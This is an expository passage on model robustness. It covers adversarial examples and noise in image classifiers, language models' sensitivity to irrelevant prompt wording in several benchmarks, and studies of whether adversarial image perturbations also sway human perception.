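Errors under random noise also imply that adversarial examples exist nearby, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image, typically has an L2 length of 39. If this noise causes an error 1% of the time and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, then by the formula from randomized smoothing the boundary is only 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away from the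 original image. An attacker therefore needs a change about 170 times shorter than the noise.

This suggests that reducing errors under noise is linked to resisting attacks, but the link is weaker for other kinds of damage. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against noise and blur but made networks less accurate on images with fog or low contrast, which change an image smoothly over large areas.

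### Wording and format in language models

Researchers test language models by changing details of the input that shouldn't matter, because text has no direct equivalent of changing every pixel by one brightness step. Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the spacing, capital letters and punctuation around the same questions. On one task, the accuracy of a model with 13 billion weights differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added an irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems, which reduced the accuracy of the models of that time by up to 65%.

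Current models are much more reliable, but not completely reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about pictures. Within a group, the questions differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires 16 correct answers in a row (four for each question in a group), the same five models averaged 86%, and the best reached 92.4%.

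If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the stricter score would be only about 61%. The actual score is higher because a model that answers a question correctly once usually does so again. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other three in its group. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had exactly one problem question. The models therefore usually had the required skill but failed because of some detail of the particular question.

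The 86% isn't a pure measure of sensitivity to wording, for three reasons:

- **Random variation.** Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, with identical input.
- **Changed answers.** Some variants have a different correct answer from the original. In 8% of wrong responses, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, so it had reacted too little to a change rather than too much.
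- **Selection.** The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so everyday questions should cause fewer errors.

Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group of four question variants about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few errors on the other three. This resembles how adversarial examples transfer between image networks, although the variant may be harder than the others.

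Reasoning longer before answering helped much more with text than with pictures. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the stricter score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects.

People are not perfectly consistent on these questions either. Four people answered the original question in each group, and all four were right in 86 of the 136 groups, or 63%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, because it comes from different people who each answered once and were not tested on the variants.

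### Do adversarial images affect people?

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested whether image changes designed to fool neural networks also fool people, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed perturbations of up to 32 brightness levels against ten networks at once, because such perturbations tend to fool other networks too. People saw each picture for only about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and then chose between two classes such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Both versions reduced image quality by a similar amount, so the loss of quality can't explain the difference.

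In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the short time limit. They showed people two versions of a picture side by side, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither contained one. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, typically by only a few percentage points, but the bias was detectable even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

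This bias in people is very different from a network's error. If people choose the "cat" version 55% of the time, the standard model of such choices implies that the average difference in how cat-like the two pictures seem is less than a fifth of the random variation in a person's impression of a single picture. The bias shows up only over many trials, and a person who picks the more cat-like of two vases still sees both as vases. An attacked network can classify the vase as a cat with almost complete confidence, and do so every time it processes that image.

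The comparison favours people in one respect, because researchers can't calculate gradients for a brain. Both studies had to use perturbations transferred from networks, and transfer usually weakens an attack even between two networks. The experiments therefore show that people are at least slightly sensitive to these patterns, but not how large an effect a perturbation designed for human vision could have.
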